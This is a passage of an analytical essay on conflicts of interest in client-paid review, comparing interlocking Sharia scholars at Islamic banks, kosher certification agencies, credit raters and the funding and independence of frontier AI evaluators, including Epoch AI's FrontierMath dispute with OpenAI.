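By September 2009, Funds@Work had found 176 scholars in 956 positions (*Shariah Scholars in the GCC*, 2009). Nizam Yaquby held 77 positions, Abdul Sattar Abu Ghuddah 72 and Mohamed Ali Elgari 64, together 22% of the total. The number of positions nearly doubled in less than a year, largely because the firm searched for longer and looked beyond the Gulf, where Yaquby held 20 of his 77 positions.

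Funds@Work counted positions at investment funds, insurers, property companies, consultancies and standard-setters as well as seats on bank boards. It could count subsidiaries of one group separately even though they tended to use the same scholars, which made some scholars look busier than they were. But a scholar who advised many banks through a consultancy might have only one recorded position.

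*How diverse are Shariah supervisory boards of Islamic banks?* (Kachkar and Yilmaz, 2022) used a narrower count that included only full Islamic commercial banks, leaving out insurers, investment companies and conventional banks that offer some Islamic products. It found 428 scholars in 522 seats at 238 banks worldwide, or about 1.2 seats per scholar. The busiest scholar held 17 seats, and only 66 scholars had more than one. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of scholars as 387, which would raise the average to about 1.35, but most scholars would still have a single seat.

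| | Funds@Work, end of 2008 | Funds@Work, September 2009 | Kachkar and Yilmaz, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The Gulf | The Gulf, plus positions abroad | 52 countries |
| Institutions | Financial companies and industry bodies | The same, after a wider search | Full Islamic commercial banks |
| Scholars | 121 | 176 | 428 |
| Positions | 498 | 956 | 522 |
| Average per scholar | 4.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
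| Share held by the ten busiest | 51% | 46% of Gulf positions | 14% |

The types of institution explain only part of the gap. In the Gulf, a few scholars dominate the boards of even full Islamic banks. Virk, Nawaz and Molyneux (2022), in *A canary in a Coalmine!*, cite earlier work by two of them in which 20 scholars held half the board seats at 47 Gulf banks. The worldwide average also includes countries such as Bangladesh, where eight banks had 71 seats between them.

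Missing names lower the worldwide figure too. Kachkar and Yilmaz found that many banks do not publish the names of their scholars. A scholar with seats at three banks would appear to have only one if two of those banks did not name their boards. The 522 seats average only 2.2 per bank, below AAOIFI's minimum of three, partly because the sample includes 29 banks in Iran, where a national body does the boards' work.

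The average is also a poor guide to how many banks a few scholars can reach. If 20 scholars hold half the seats and banks fill their three-member boards at random, seven boards in eight will include at least one of the 20. Kachkar and Yilmaz cite a 2016 industry report that counted 952 scholars, ten of whom served 497 institutions, about 76% of those with Sharia boards. Most institutions can therefore depend on the same few people even if most scholars have only one or two seats.

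Kok and Shahgholian (2023), in *The impact of proximity within elite corporate networks*, mapped the links between institutions that shared a scholar. In 2015, 88 of the 109 institutions in their data belonged to a single connected cluster, and well over half of the links crossed a national border. The number of links had risen from 251 in 2011 to 418, but the number of institutions had also grown, and the share of possible pairs with a direct link had fallen from 9.8% to only 7.1%.

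### What sharing a scholar can do

A scholar with 77 positions, each with a quarterly meeting, would have 308 meetings a year, more than one every working day. Related companies can hold joint meetings, so the real number may be much lower. Still, a scholar with little time for each file will rely more on the bank's staff to tell him what is in it, which is one way reviewers are captured.

Banks also worry that shared scholars will reveal their secrets. Gavin and Wilkinson reported in *Scholars in demand* that several leading banks shared nearly the same group of scholars. Bilal might review Bank A's plans for a new savings account in March and a rival account for Bank B in April. Many bankers reply that respected scholars keep confidences, but Mehmet Asutay of Durham University objected that good corporate governance cannot rely on people's goodwill. Bilal might also pass on an idea unintentionally,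 because he can't forget how Bank A solved a problem when Bank B asks him about the same one.

However, shared reviewers also spread good practice. If Bilal discovers at Bank A that a broker has sold the same copper to two customers, he can ask Bank B to check its own brokers. *Setting 'Other' Standards* (Bassens, Derudder and Witlox, 2011) describes scholars with several seats as setting and spreading standards across the industry.

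Shared scholars also make it harder for a bank to shop for a lenient verdict, since the scholar who rejected a product may sit on the next board the bank tries. A scholar with many clients may have less to fear from losing one.

But banks may have chosen those scholars for their leniency. If every bank looks for the most accommodating scholar with a good reputation, they will all end up with the same few people. Virk and colleagues suggest that managers and owners may prefer a small group of accommodating scholars. Asutay similarly told Gavin and Wilkinson that banks favour "pragmatists", who treat Sharia as a set of technical rules. Interlocks could therefore make the whole industry stricter or more lenient, and we can't tell which has happened by counting board seats.

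The industry's best-known scholars sometimes rule against its interests. In November 2007 Taqi Usmani, who chaired AAOIFI's Sharia board, declared that most sukuk resembled interest-bearing bonds too closely. Bassens and colleagues report that companies issued 40% less sukuk in the first half of 2008 than a year earlier. The credit crisis was also making borrowing harder, so his statement probably caused only part of the fall.

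Sharing scholars also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose any scholar has a 1% chance of being wrong about a common contract. If 100 banks each rely on a different scholar, and the scholars err independently, an average of one bank will use an invalid contract. If all 100 rely on the same scholar, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no bank is affected and a 1% chance that all are. If all are affected, customers have no sound bank to move to. The other scholars on each board might catch the mistake, but they are less likely to if the same group sits together at many banks.

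### Are qualified scholars scarce?

Banks usually defend interlocks by pointing to a shortage of scholars. The job requires years of training in Islamic commercial law and enough knowledge of finance to follow a complicated deal. Humayon Dar, who ran the advisory firm Dar Al Istithmar, told Gavin and Wilkinson that about 260 scholars worldwide had the necessary financial knowledge. The rating agency Moody's put the number of Islamic institutions at around 300. Dar added that customers favour scholars they know, so a bank with three scholars from the Far East would probably fail if it sold to Gulf customers.

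If 300 institutions each had three board seats and nobody served twice, they would need 900 scholars. If 260 people shared those seats equally, each would hold about 3.5. Dar's estimate therefore justifies considerable overlap, but it doesn't explain why a few scholars held more than 60 positions while many held one.

In Bahrain, 26 of the 51 scholars whom Funds@Work identified held only one position, and the firm called the shortage of scholars a myth. That claim is too strong, because a scholar qualified for a small insurer's board may not be ready for a large bank's. Both sides also had a commercial interest. Dar's company advised banks on choosing scholars, and Funds@Work helped launch an online directory of more than 300 of them, according to Funds Europe's *Shedding light on Sharia scholarship* (2010).

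The shortage may be of famous scholars. Depositors look for names they recognise, and scholars struggle to become well known without first getting board seats. Training more people would not solve this. But the supply does seem to respond to demand. According to Gavin and Wilkinson, Malaysia's limit of one board per scholar greatly increased the number of scholars serving.

### Do banks with shared scholars perform better?

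The main studies of interlocks look at how they relate to bank performance. *Who appropriates centrality rents?* (Gözübüyük, Kock and Ünal, 2020) studied a network of 367 scholars and 396 institutions in 31 countries and found that institutions whose scholars were more central in the network performed worse. The relationship was weaker in countries with stronger government regulation and stronger where the Islamic finance industry had better-developed institutions of its own. Ünal is the founder of Funds@Work.

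Gözübüyük and colleagues argue that well-connected scholars lend a bank legitimacy but also neglect their duties and let information leak to competitors. On this account, the scholars keep most of the benefit of their connections, while the banks are harmed by the neglect and leaks. The results fit that explanation, but poor performance is not direct evidence of either.

Kok and Shahgholian followed 140 institutions in 16 countries from 2011 to 2015 and tested whether three kinds of connection were related to return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything the institution owns).

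| Measure | What it captures | In the three-bank example | Relation to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links | How many institutions share a scholar with this one | Bank B has two, the others one each | None found |
| Bridging | How often this institution lies on the shortest route between two others | Only Bank B, between A and C | No reliable relation |
| Closeness | How few steps it takes to reach the others | Bank B averages one step, the others 1.5 | Best at a middle distance |

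They suggest that being near well-connected scholars brings a bank useful information up to a point, after which it gets more than it can use. This finding is fragile because closeness was the only one of the three measures to support their predictions, and the statistical term that bends the curve was significant only at the loosest conventional level. Their method also relied on changes within each institution over time, although they describe the network's structure as fairly stable. They explain the closeness scale in two incompatible ways, so it's hard to know which end means closer, but a middle distance comes out best either way.

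Virk and colleagues reached a different result for Gulf Islamic banks between 2007 and 2017. Banks where the 20 most prominent scholars held a larger share of the board's seats had higher profits and market values, but the relationship was negative when one of the 20 chaired the board. The studies covered different countries and years, which may explain some of the disagreement. Profitable banks may also be better able to afford famous scholars, in which case the profits came first.

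Even if the studies agreed, profit would be a poor measure of honest review. A bank with $1 billion of assets that earns $15 million has a return of 1.5%. If its scholars discover that $3 million of those earnings came from forbidden transactions, the bank gives that money to charity and its return falls to 1.2%. If the board never looked, the return would stay at 1.5%. Rejecting a lucrative product would also reduce profit. A famous scholar, meanwhile, can attract deposits without reviewing anything.

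Kachkar and Yilmaz cite a 2012 study by Alman of 82 Islamic banks, which found that the banks took more risks when their boards included top-ranked scholars who held several seats. A bank can take large commercial risks without breaking Sharia, so this doesn't necessarily mean the scholars were permissive.

Virk and colleagues call for research that tests how well boards do their job. A separate panel could review a random sample of approved products with the names of the banks and scholars removed. If the panel rejected 30% of the products approved by the busiest scholars but only 10% of similar products approved by others, there would be good reason to think that busy scholars were more lenient or less careful. The panel would need members from several schools of religious law so that it did not count honest differences of doctrine as errors.

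### Shared evaluators and funders in AI

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) provides the closest equivalent to these counts for AI. It traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that carried them out and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared across several developers, and some had received money from developers they helped evaluate.

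These figures count evaluations, so an outsider's month-long investigation and a test that a developer ran in an afternoon would each count as one. Outsiders might therefore have done more or less than a third of the work.

METR is one of the shared evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also recommends methods to others. If one of those methods missed a type of dangerous behaviour, assessments of both companies could have the same gap, and so could the work of anyone who followed METR's advice.

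Brundage and colleagues described a small and specialised field, so the scarcity defence is probably stronger for AI than for Islamic banking. A developer that wants an outside opinion on biological weapons may have only two or three serious candidates, and its competitors will approach the same ones.

Confidentiality agreements keep an evaluator from sharing one developer's secrets with another, but they can also keep it from spreading good practice. An evaluator that finds a flaw in one developer's safeguards may be unable to warn another developer with the same flaw.

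The mapping also found that a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the evaluators, and that chance alone would not produce so much concentration. The comparison with chance matters because some overlap is likely in any small field. If three evaluators each picked one of four funders at random, at least two would share a funder 63% of the time.

Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, supports work that FAR.AI and Apart Research are both doing for the European AI Office, testing whether AI models manipulate people. A shared funder is a weaker link than a shared evaluator, because a donor does not normally decide an evaluation's findings. But a donor can still influence which risks receive attention, and if Founders Pledge lost interest in manipulation, both organisations would lose its support for that work at once.

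The map includes only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses many other links, such as past jobs, friendships, job offers and an evaluator's investments. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, discloses in *Support us* that it puts some of its money into semiconductor and AI shares.

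The map also depends on what developers put in their system cards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI agreed on excerpts with its outside evaluators but had the final say over what its cards included. If a developer left a critical evaluation out of its card altogether, neither that evaluation nor any link it created would appear among the 519.

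## Reputation: when fear of exposure keeps a reviewer honest

Defenders of client-pays review have a serious reply to the worry about fees, which is that a reviewer sells the trust buyers place in its name. If it approves a bad product to please one client and is caught, its approval loses value for every other client too. A reviewer with many clients would therefore be foolish to cheat for any one of them.

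### Losing one client or losing them all

Suppose a reviewer has *N* clients who pay equal fees. If it refuses to approve a product, it loses that client and keeps the other *N* − 1. If it gives a false approval, it keeps all *N* unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses them all. If *q* is again the chance of exposure, a false approval leaves the reviewer with (1 − *q*)*N* clients on average, so honesty pays when

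*N* − 1 > (1 − *q*)*N*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/*N*.

A reviewer with 40 clients is better off being honest if the chance of exposure is above 2.5%, but for a reviewer with four clients the chance has to be above 25%. An occasional leak could therefore keep a large reviewer honest but would do little to deter a small one from dishonesty.

The result depends on several assumptions. Changing one at a time gives these thresholds:

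| Assumption | 40 clients | Four clients |
|---|---|---|
| The simple case | 2.5% | 25% |
| Only one refused client in five leaves | 0.5% | 5% |
| Exposure drives away only a quarter of the clients | 10% | 100% |
| Exposure comes ten years later, and the reviewer discounts the future at 10% a year | 6.5% | 65% |

If one client supplies 30% of a reviewer's fees, the chance of exposure must be 30% to offset the incentive to keep that client, however many small clients the reviewer also has.

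The arithmetic also treats the reviewer as a single person. Arthur Andersen had strong reasons to be strict with Enron, which provided a small share of the firm's revenue and whose scandal destroyed it. But the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it much more than the firm did. A firm's concern for its reputation protects the public only if the firm controls the employees who could damage that reputation.

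### Do clients want a strict reviewer?

The most doubtful assumption is that exposure drives clients away. A false approval deceives the client's customers, but the client may have been glad to get it. Suppose that after news of a lenient approval, a reviewer loses 30 of its 40 clients but attracts 20 firms seeking leniency. The net loss is ten clients, so the chance of exposure needed to deter the reviewer rises from 2.5% to 10%. If ten clients leave and 15 arrive, the reviewer gains five clients, and even certain exposure would not deter it.

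Firms would usually like a reviewer who asks little of them and whom their customers trust. They can have both if customers can't tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. The reputation argument therefore depends on whether the people who rely on the verdict notice mistakes and act on them.

*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) describes how fire insurers paid for the first tests by Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that certifies electrical goods and building materials, and made their cover depend on approved materials. From 1916 the laboratory was funded by fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, and it charged the same whether a product passed or failed. Insurers had to pay for the damage if a label was wrong, so they investigated fires for signs of bad certification, and a label they no longer trusted was of little use to a manufacturer.

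The credit rating agencies had famous names and many clients too, but they gave top grades to mortgage securities that failed. Lytton's explanation, according to WHYY's *Limits of federal regulation*, is that the sellers paid for the ratings and nobody had found a way for the investors to pay instead. That can't be the whole difference, because food companies also pay kosher certifiers and manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories. Some investors may also have preferred generous grades. A pension fund limited to top-rated securities could earn more interest without breaking its rules if an agency gave a risky security the top grade.

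### Kosher fraud and the rise of the agencies

Food is kosher if it meets Jewish dietary law, which sets rules for which animals people may eat, how to slaughter them, and how to keep meat separate from milk. Kosher beef looks like any other beef, so buyers can't check the label themselves, even after eating the meat. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Industry and consumer groups put the figure between 50% and 65%.

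In Europe, Jewish community councils with government backing had issued exclusive licences to sell kosher meat. American councils had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's rulings could join another synagogue. There were too few government inspectors to make up for this. In the late 1930s, New York's city and state authorities together had 16 full-time kosher inspectors for 18,000 food businesses in the city, or more than 1,100 per inspector.

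The shift to packaged food gave producers less to gain by cheating. Kosher meat needs a trained slaughterer and supervision from slaughter to sale, so a butcher could save a good deal on every cut by substituting ordinary meat. A factory may need an inspection only weekly, or even yearly. If a bakery spends $20,000 a year on inspections and makes two million cakes, the inspections add one cent to the cost of each cake, so the bakery would save almost nothing by cheating. Some of the later improvement must have come from this change, regardless of what the certifiers did.

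The certifiers also changed. Congregational rabbis had often supplemented their salaries by certifying food, and the companies paid them directly. A rabbi who certified a single factory had an *N* of one, so on the arithmetic alone he would never gain by refusing to certify it. In 1950, Alexander Rosenberg took over the certification service of the Orthodox Union (OU), a non-profit association of synagogues. He used the rabbis' conflict of interest as a selling point for the OU, where companies paid the central office and inspectors received fixed salaries whether or not a product passed.

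Clients still paid the OU to review them, but it had a brand to protect, and its inspectors had no fee that depended on their verdicts. It grew from 37 client companies in 1945 to 475 in 1970, which cut the average client's share of its business from 2.7% to 0.2%.

Rosenberg persuaded food companies that certification would help them sell to everyone. Observant Jews were concentrated in big cities, and winning their business could earn a product a better place on the shelf. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines, the cake mix brand, told Lytton that sales to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in the two months after OU certification, though other things may have contributed. Companies that expect gains like this want a certificate that observant customers will accept, and those customers would not accept a cheap one from an unknown rabbi.

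### Why the agencies became reliable

Lytton gives much of the credit to watchful buyers. More than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher. About 8% of them, roughly one million people, are religious Jews, who read labels closely. If a package is marked *pareve*, meaning free of milk and meat, but lists whey among its ingredients, someone will call the agency's hotline and tell friends. The other 92% of buyers benefit without checking labels themselves.

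The protection covers only what the watchful buyers check. Lytton's Food Safety News article *Kosher Certification* reports an OU executive's estimate that about a third of kosher consumers believe kosher food meets better safety standards. The head of Star-K, another large agency, says its inspectors are not trained health inspectors. A shopper who buys kosher chicken to avoid salmonella is relying on a reputation that the agencies earned for checking religious compliance.

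Competition between brands adds to the pressure. The United States has more than 300 kosher agencies, and the five largest have over 80% of the market. They train inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law, forbid gifts from clients and publish alerts about their own mistakes. An industry expert told Lytton that admitting mistakes makes an agency more believable. But some agencies compete by applying more lenient standards to attract buyers outside the religious mainstream, which does no harm if buyers know what each symbol means.

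The agencies also depend on each other's approvals. Suppose one agency certifies a vanilla extract and another certifies an ice cream made with it. If the second agency distrusts the first, it can refuse to certify the ice cream until the manufacturer finds different vanilla. The vanilla company then loses a sale, so it has a commercial reason to choose a certifier that other agencies respect. This is probably the best answer to the doubt about what clients want, because they can lose sales by choosing a lenient certifier. It also means that experts decide whether to accept the vanilla, and they can check far more than a shopper can.

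Lytton's last ingredient is a shared mission. Many religious Jews regard causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food as a grave sin. The rabbis who run the agencies often lead local congregations, and they pray with their competitors at trade meetings. In AI evaluation, critics treat social ties as a route to capture. The rabbis have long friendships with people at food companies, but they also have to face their customers in the synagogue.

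The figures suggest that certification is reliable, though each has limits. The OU certifies about half a million products a year, investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50, but it can count only the cases it hears about. New York State's inspections are better evidence because they were independent of the certifying agencies. Between 2005 and 2010, state inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 factories, found four violations of the kosher fraud law and issued 16 warnings. In 2011 the state dismissed ten of its eleven kosher inspectors to save money, so outside checks of this kind have largely ended.

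Auditing paid for by the client has produced much worse results elsewhere in the food industry. A private auditor gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof. Shoppers do not choose peanut butter by the name of its safety auditor, so the auditor had no reputation with them to lose.

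Lytton identified his conditions by studying two successes, kosher food and fire safety, so it is hard to tell which conditions are necessary. Watchful buyers might be enough without a religious mission, or mutual reliance might explain most of the success. A stronger test would compare many certification systems, including failures that had some of the same features.

### The Los Angeles meat scandal of 2013

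The Rabbinical Council of California (RCC), the leading kosher agency in Los Angeles, certified Doheny Glatt Kosher Meats, a butcher in the city that also supplied caterers. *Glatt* is a stricter grade of kosher meat. On March 24, 2013, the day before Passover, the RCC received surveillance video of apparent violations at the shop. It withdrew its certification within hours, according to Jewish Journal's *Statement from the Rabbinical Council of California on Doheny Meats* (2013).

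The video showed workers bringing in boxes of meat at night without the required supervision. The Forward's *How kosher meat scandal exploded in Los Angeles* reported that the RCC's inspector had broken its rules by leaving the premises. PBS SoCal's *Kosher food supplier sued a second time* reported that Doheny's owner first denied wrongdoing but later made admissions to a group of rabbis.

The RCC's own checks had not caught the fraud at Doheny. Eric Agaki, a private investigator, had spent about 150 unpaid hours on the case since August 2012, which would have cost a client $18,750 at his usual rate. Jewish Journal's *Doheny Kosher scandal* (2013) also quoted Daryl Schwartz, a former competitor of Doheny's. Schwartz said that from 2010 he had repeatedly told the RCC's kosher administrator about empty boxes and fraudulent labels, and that the administrator always promised to look into it.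 A competitor has an obvious motive to complain, which may explain a slow response, but Agaki's evidence later matched what Schwartz said he had reported.

Concern for its reputation seems to have discouraged the RCC from investigating before the video and pushed it to act quickly afterwards. Following up Schwartz's tip might have produced proof that the agency's own supervision had failed. Once there was footage that a television station could broadcast, the agency could not wait even a day without risking its reputation. Fear of exposure gives a reviewer a reason to avoid mistakes, but also a reason not to look for those it has already made.

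The RCC ruled that customers could still eat any meat they had bought from Doheny before 3 p.m. that day. The ruling spared hundreds of families a ruined Passover and also made the agency's failure less serious. Shefler's *Kosher scandals like Doheny are rare, but not unheard of* describes RCC members telephoning Rabbi Yisroel Belsky in Brooklyn for an outside opinion before they ruled.

Industry insiders told Shefler that such scandals are rare. Jewish Journal's *Orthodox L.A. philanthropist buys Doheny meats* dates the previous comparable one in Los Angeles to 1990. But if Schwartz's account is right, Doheny broke the rules for more than two years before the scandal, so counting scandals will miss any butcher who breaks the rules without being filmed.

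### Israeli inspectors on the restaurant's payroll

Israel kept an arrangement much like the one Rosenberg had campaigned against. Under a 1983 law, only the Chief Rabbinate and the rabbis it authorises may certify a restaurant as kosher. But the restaurant has usually paid the inspector's wages, so an inspector who reports a violation may be reporting his own employer.

In 2017 the State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor, criticised this dependence as a conflict of interest and found serious weaknesses in how the rabbinate supervised its inspectors. The comparison with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, because the rabbinate also had a legal monopoly. An American food company can leave an agency whose symbol has lost its value, but an Israeli restaurant had no other source for a kosher certificate. The rabbinate could therefore keep nearly all its clients after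 a scandal, so in the arithmetic above it would have lost almost nothing from exposure.

Reform has moved slowly. In September 2017 Israel's High Court allowed restaurants without a rabbinate certificate to tell customers truthfully what standards they followed and who supervised them. Tzohar, an organisation of Orthodox rabbis, began offering its own supervision the next year. In November 2021 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law letting private agencies issue kosher certificates from January 2023 under the rabbinate's oversight. The coalition that took office in December 2022 had agreed to reverse that law, and in 2025 the rabbinate still controlled the use of the word "kosher".

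Opponents feared that private agencies would win restaurants by relaxing their standards, as rating agencies had won business from banks. Supporters could point to the American agencies as a counterexample. Who is right probably depends on whether enough Israeli diners would learn to tell the agencies apart. Opening the market also would not change the inspectors' pay unless the new agencies employed them directly.

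### Do scholars' names move share prices?

If a scholar's reputation is worth money to a company, share prices might reflect it. Researchers can test this with an event study, which measures how a share price reacts to news. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose it usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the company announces a sukuk and the share then rises 1.7% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 0.5 percentage points are the abnormal return, which the researchers attribute to the announcement.

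*Do the type of sukuk and choice of shari'a scholar matter?* (Godlewski, Turk-Ariss and Weill, 2016) applied this method to 131 sukuk from eight countries, issued between 2006 and 2013. Issuers' shares did better when the certifying scholar had a stronger reputation, when the scholar was closer to the issuer, and when the sukuk was an *ijara*, which is based on a lease, like the office block in the earlier example. The number of scholars who endorsed the sukuk made no clear difference, according to Zawya's *The ingredients for a successful sukuk*.

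The result on reputation supports part of the argument, since it gives companies a reason to hire scholars whom investors respect. But we can't tell from it why investors respect them. Investors might value a scholar because he is strict, because his approval makes the certificates easier to resell, or because they have heard of him. Stronger companies may also hire more famous scholars, so investors could be reacting partly to the company.

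The result on closeness is harder to reconcile with the argument. If investors valued independence, a scholar's ties to the issuer should lower the share price. Perhaps investors thought a scholar who knew the company would review it better. But an event study of this kind measures gains to the issuer's shareholders, who benefit if the company raises money easily, even if the scholar was too lenient. Buyers of the sukuk have more reason to worry about leniency.

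Investors also follow scholars whose lists cover many companies. *The Impact of Shari'a Compliance Advices*, a study for Saudi Arabia's market regulator, describes earlier research on Saudi shares from 2002 to 2015. When a list by the scholar Mohmad Al-Osaimi classified a share as Islamic, its price began to move more closely with the prices of other Islamic shares. Scholars' opinions evidently affect what people buy, but neither study tested what happens to a scholar who approves something he should have refused.

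### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

AI evaluation had its own test of reputation in early 2025. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, had announced a benchmark called FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Earlier models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark came to light the same day, through a footnote in Epoch's paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

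In January an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the online forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying and had assumed that only Epoch would see the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

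Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on the forum and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He first attributed the silence to the contract. But Epoch later conceded in a statement that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so some of the secrecy was Epoch's own fault.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be little comfort, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a developer could benefit without training on the problems. For example, it could test 20 versions of a training method on FrontierMath and keep the one that scored best. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of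 the industry, used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished the hidden problems and tested the model itself. Some outsiders thought the criticism was excessive. Rute (2025), on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, agreed that Epoch had made a huge mistake but noted that many earlier benchmarks had been entirely public, so anyone could have trained on them.

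Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It appears to have kept the promise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which covers a later benchmark of unsolved problems, names that benchmark's funder, Schmidt Sciences, at the top. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions to those problems, and commits to giving every buyer the same terms and none exclusive access.

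Epoch also published results that were unfavourable to its sponsor. In April 2025 it reported that o3 had solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, notes that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the problem set had since changed, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Publishing the lower scores was some evidence that Epoch's judgement was independent, although after January it had a strong incentive to prove that.

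Epoch seems to have lost little money over the affair. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from its main donor, Coefficient Giving, in April 2025, about double the donor's general grant of a year earlier. It lists another $22.7 million from the same donor in October 2026. OpenAI was still a client in 2026, and Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned work after the dispute. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* still used the benchmark in April 2026, with the disclosure attached. The list of funders cannot show how many mathematicians declined later invitations or how many readers trust Epoch's results less.

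In the simple model, a reviewer loses all its clients once it is exposed, but nothing like that happened to Epoch. Forgiveness may have been reasonable, because Epoch had hidden a conflict of interest but had not published a false score, and it admitted the mistake quickly. But OpenAI, the client, had itself asked for the secrecy, so it had no reason to leave when the secret came out. Any punishment had to come from donors, contributors and readers.

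In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42% of the set. Epoch announced the errors itself, much as kosher agencies publish alerts about their own mistakes. Critics had uncovered the benchmark's funding within about two months of its launch, but the faulty problems stayed in use for a year and a half, partly because outsiders could not check questions that Epoch had to keep secret.

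## Common standards: AAOIFI and its AI counterparts

Fear of exposure can discipline a reviewer only if others can tell that a verdict was wrong. A common standard helps by giving them something to compare the verdict with. Standards can settle three matters.

| What the standard settles | Example from Islamic banking | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as compliant | Whether a bank may arrange both sales in a tawarruq | How much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release |
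| How to carry out a review | How many copper purchases to check against warehouse records | How long to test a model, and with what access |
| Who may review | Whether a bank's director may sit on its Sharia board | Whether an evaluator may own shares in the developer |

A profession can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Even if every scholar were highly qualified and had no ties to the bank, the bank could still shop among them if they disagreed about tawarruq.

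### Who writes AAOIFI's standards and who must follow them

According to Maurer's *Form versus substance* (2010), a consortium of Islamic financial firms founded AAOIFI in 1991, and the industry sponsors it. Central banks, accounting firms and law firms have also joined. Before AAOIFI, each bank's Sharia board had largely worked out its own rules. AAOIFI's Sharia standards cover what counts as compliant for different types of contract, while its auditing and governance standards cover how to review compliance and who may do it.

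AAOIFI's audit rules leave a good deal to each bank. *Sharīʿah Audit Guidelines in Islamic Financial Institutions*, by Iqbal, Muhammad and Shahzad, compares six regulators and standard-setters and finds AAOIFI's approach flexible, whereas Pakistan's central bank prescribes the procedure in detail.

AAOIFI cannot enforce its standards, so they bind only where a national regulator adopts them. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates require Islamic banks to follow them. The State Bank of Pakistan adopts them one at a time, and adopted the one on sukuk with its own amendments. In Saudi Arabia they are voluntary but serve as a benchmark (Issa, Doulai and Nsouli, *Impact of AAOIFI's Shariah Standard No 62 on Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Malaysia relies on the rulings of its own national council.

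AAOIFI's older rules on who may review, such as the ban on directors joining the Sharia board, cover a scholar's ties to a single bank. They don't limit how many boards a scholar may join, so they don't prevent interlocks between banks.

AAOIFI's own scholars have interlocks of this kind. Maurer writes that many of its jurists also sit on the Sharia boards of financial firms, though he gives no count. The three busiest scholars in the Funds@Work survey of 2009 all belonged to AAOIFI's Sharia board. The overlap is partly deliberate, because AAOIFI has chosen the board's members from scholars who serve its member institutions and central banks. These scholars know the contracts best, but when they write a strict rule, they also restrict their own clients.

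### Usmani's objection to most sukuk

Taqi Usmani chaired AAOIFI's Sharia board when he criticised the sukuk market in November 2007. VoxEU's *Quo vadis Islamic finance* reports that he indicated 85% of Gulf sukuk did not comply with Sharia. That now-famous figure does not appear in his written argument, which IslamiCity's *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications* reproduces. In it, he wrote that virtually all sukuk guaranteed the return of investors' money, much as a bond does.

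Suppose investors pay $100 million for some warehouses, and a company manages the warehouses for them for five years. If the investors really own the business, they receive whatever it earns and, at the end, whatever the warehouses are worth. Usmani described three terms that issuers added to make the payments resemble a bond's. With an interest benchmark of 5%, the terms would work like this:

| What happens | Investors receive as true owners | Investors receive with the added terms |
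|---|---|---|
| The warehouses earn $8 million in a year | $8 million | $5 million; the manager keeps $3 million as an "incentive" |
| They earn $3 million in a year | $3 million | $5 million, of which $2 million is a loan from the manager |
| They are worth $130 million at the end | $130 million | $100 million, because the manager has promised to buy them at face value |
| They are worth $70 million at the end | $70 million | $100 million, for the same reason |

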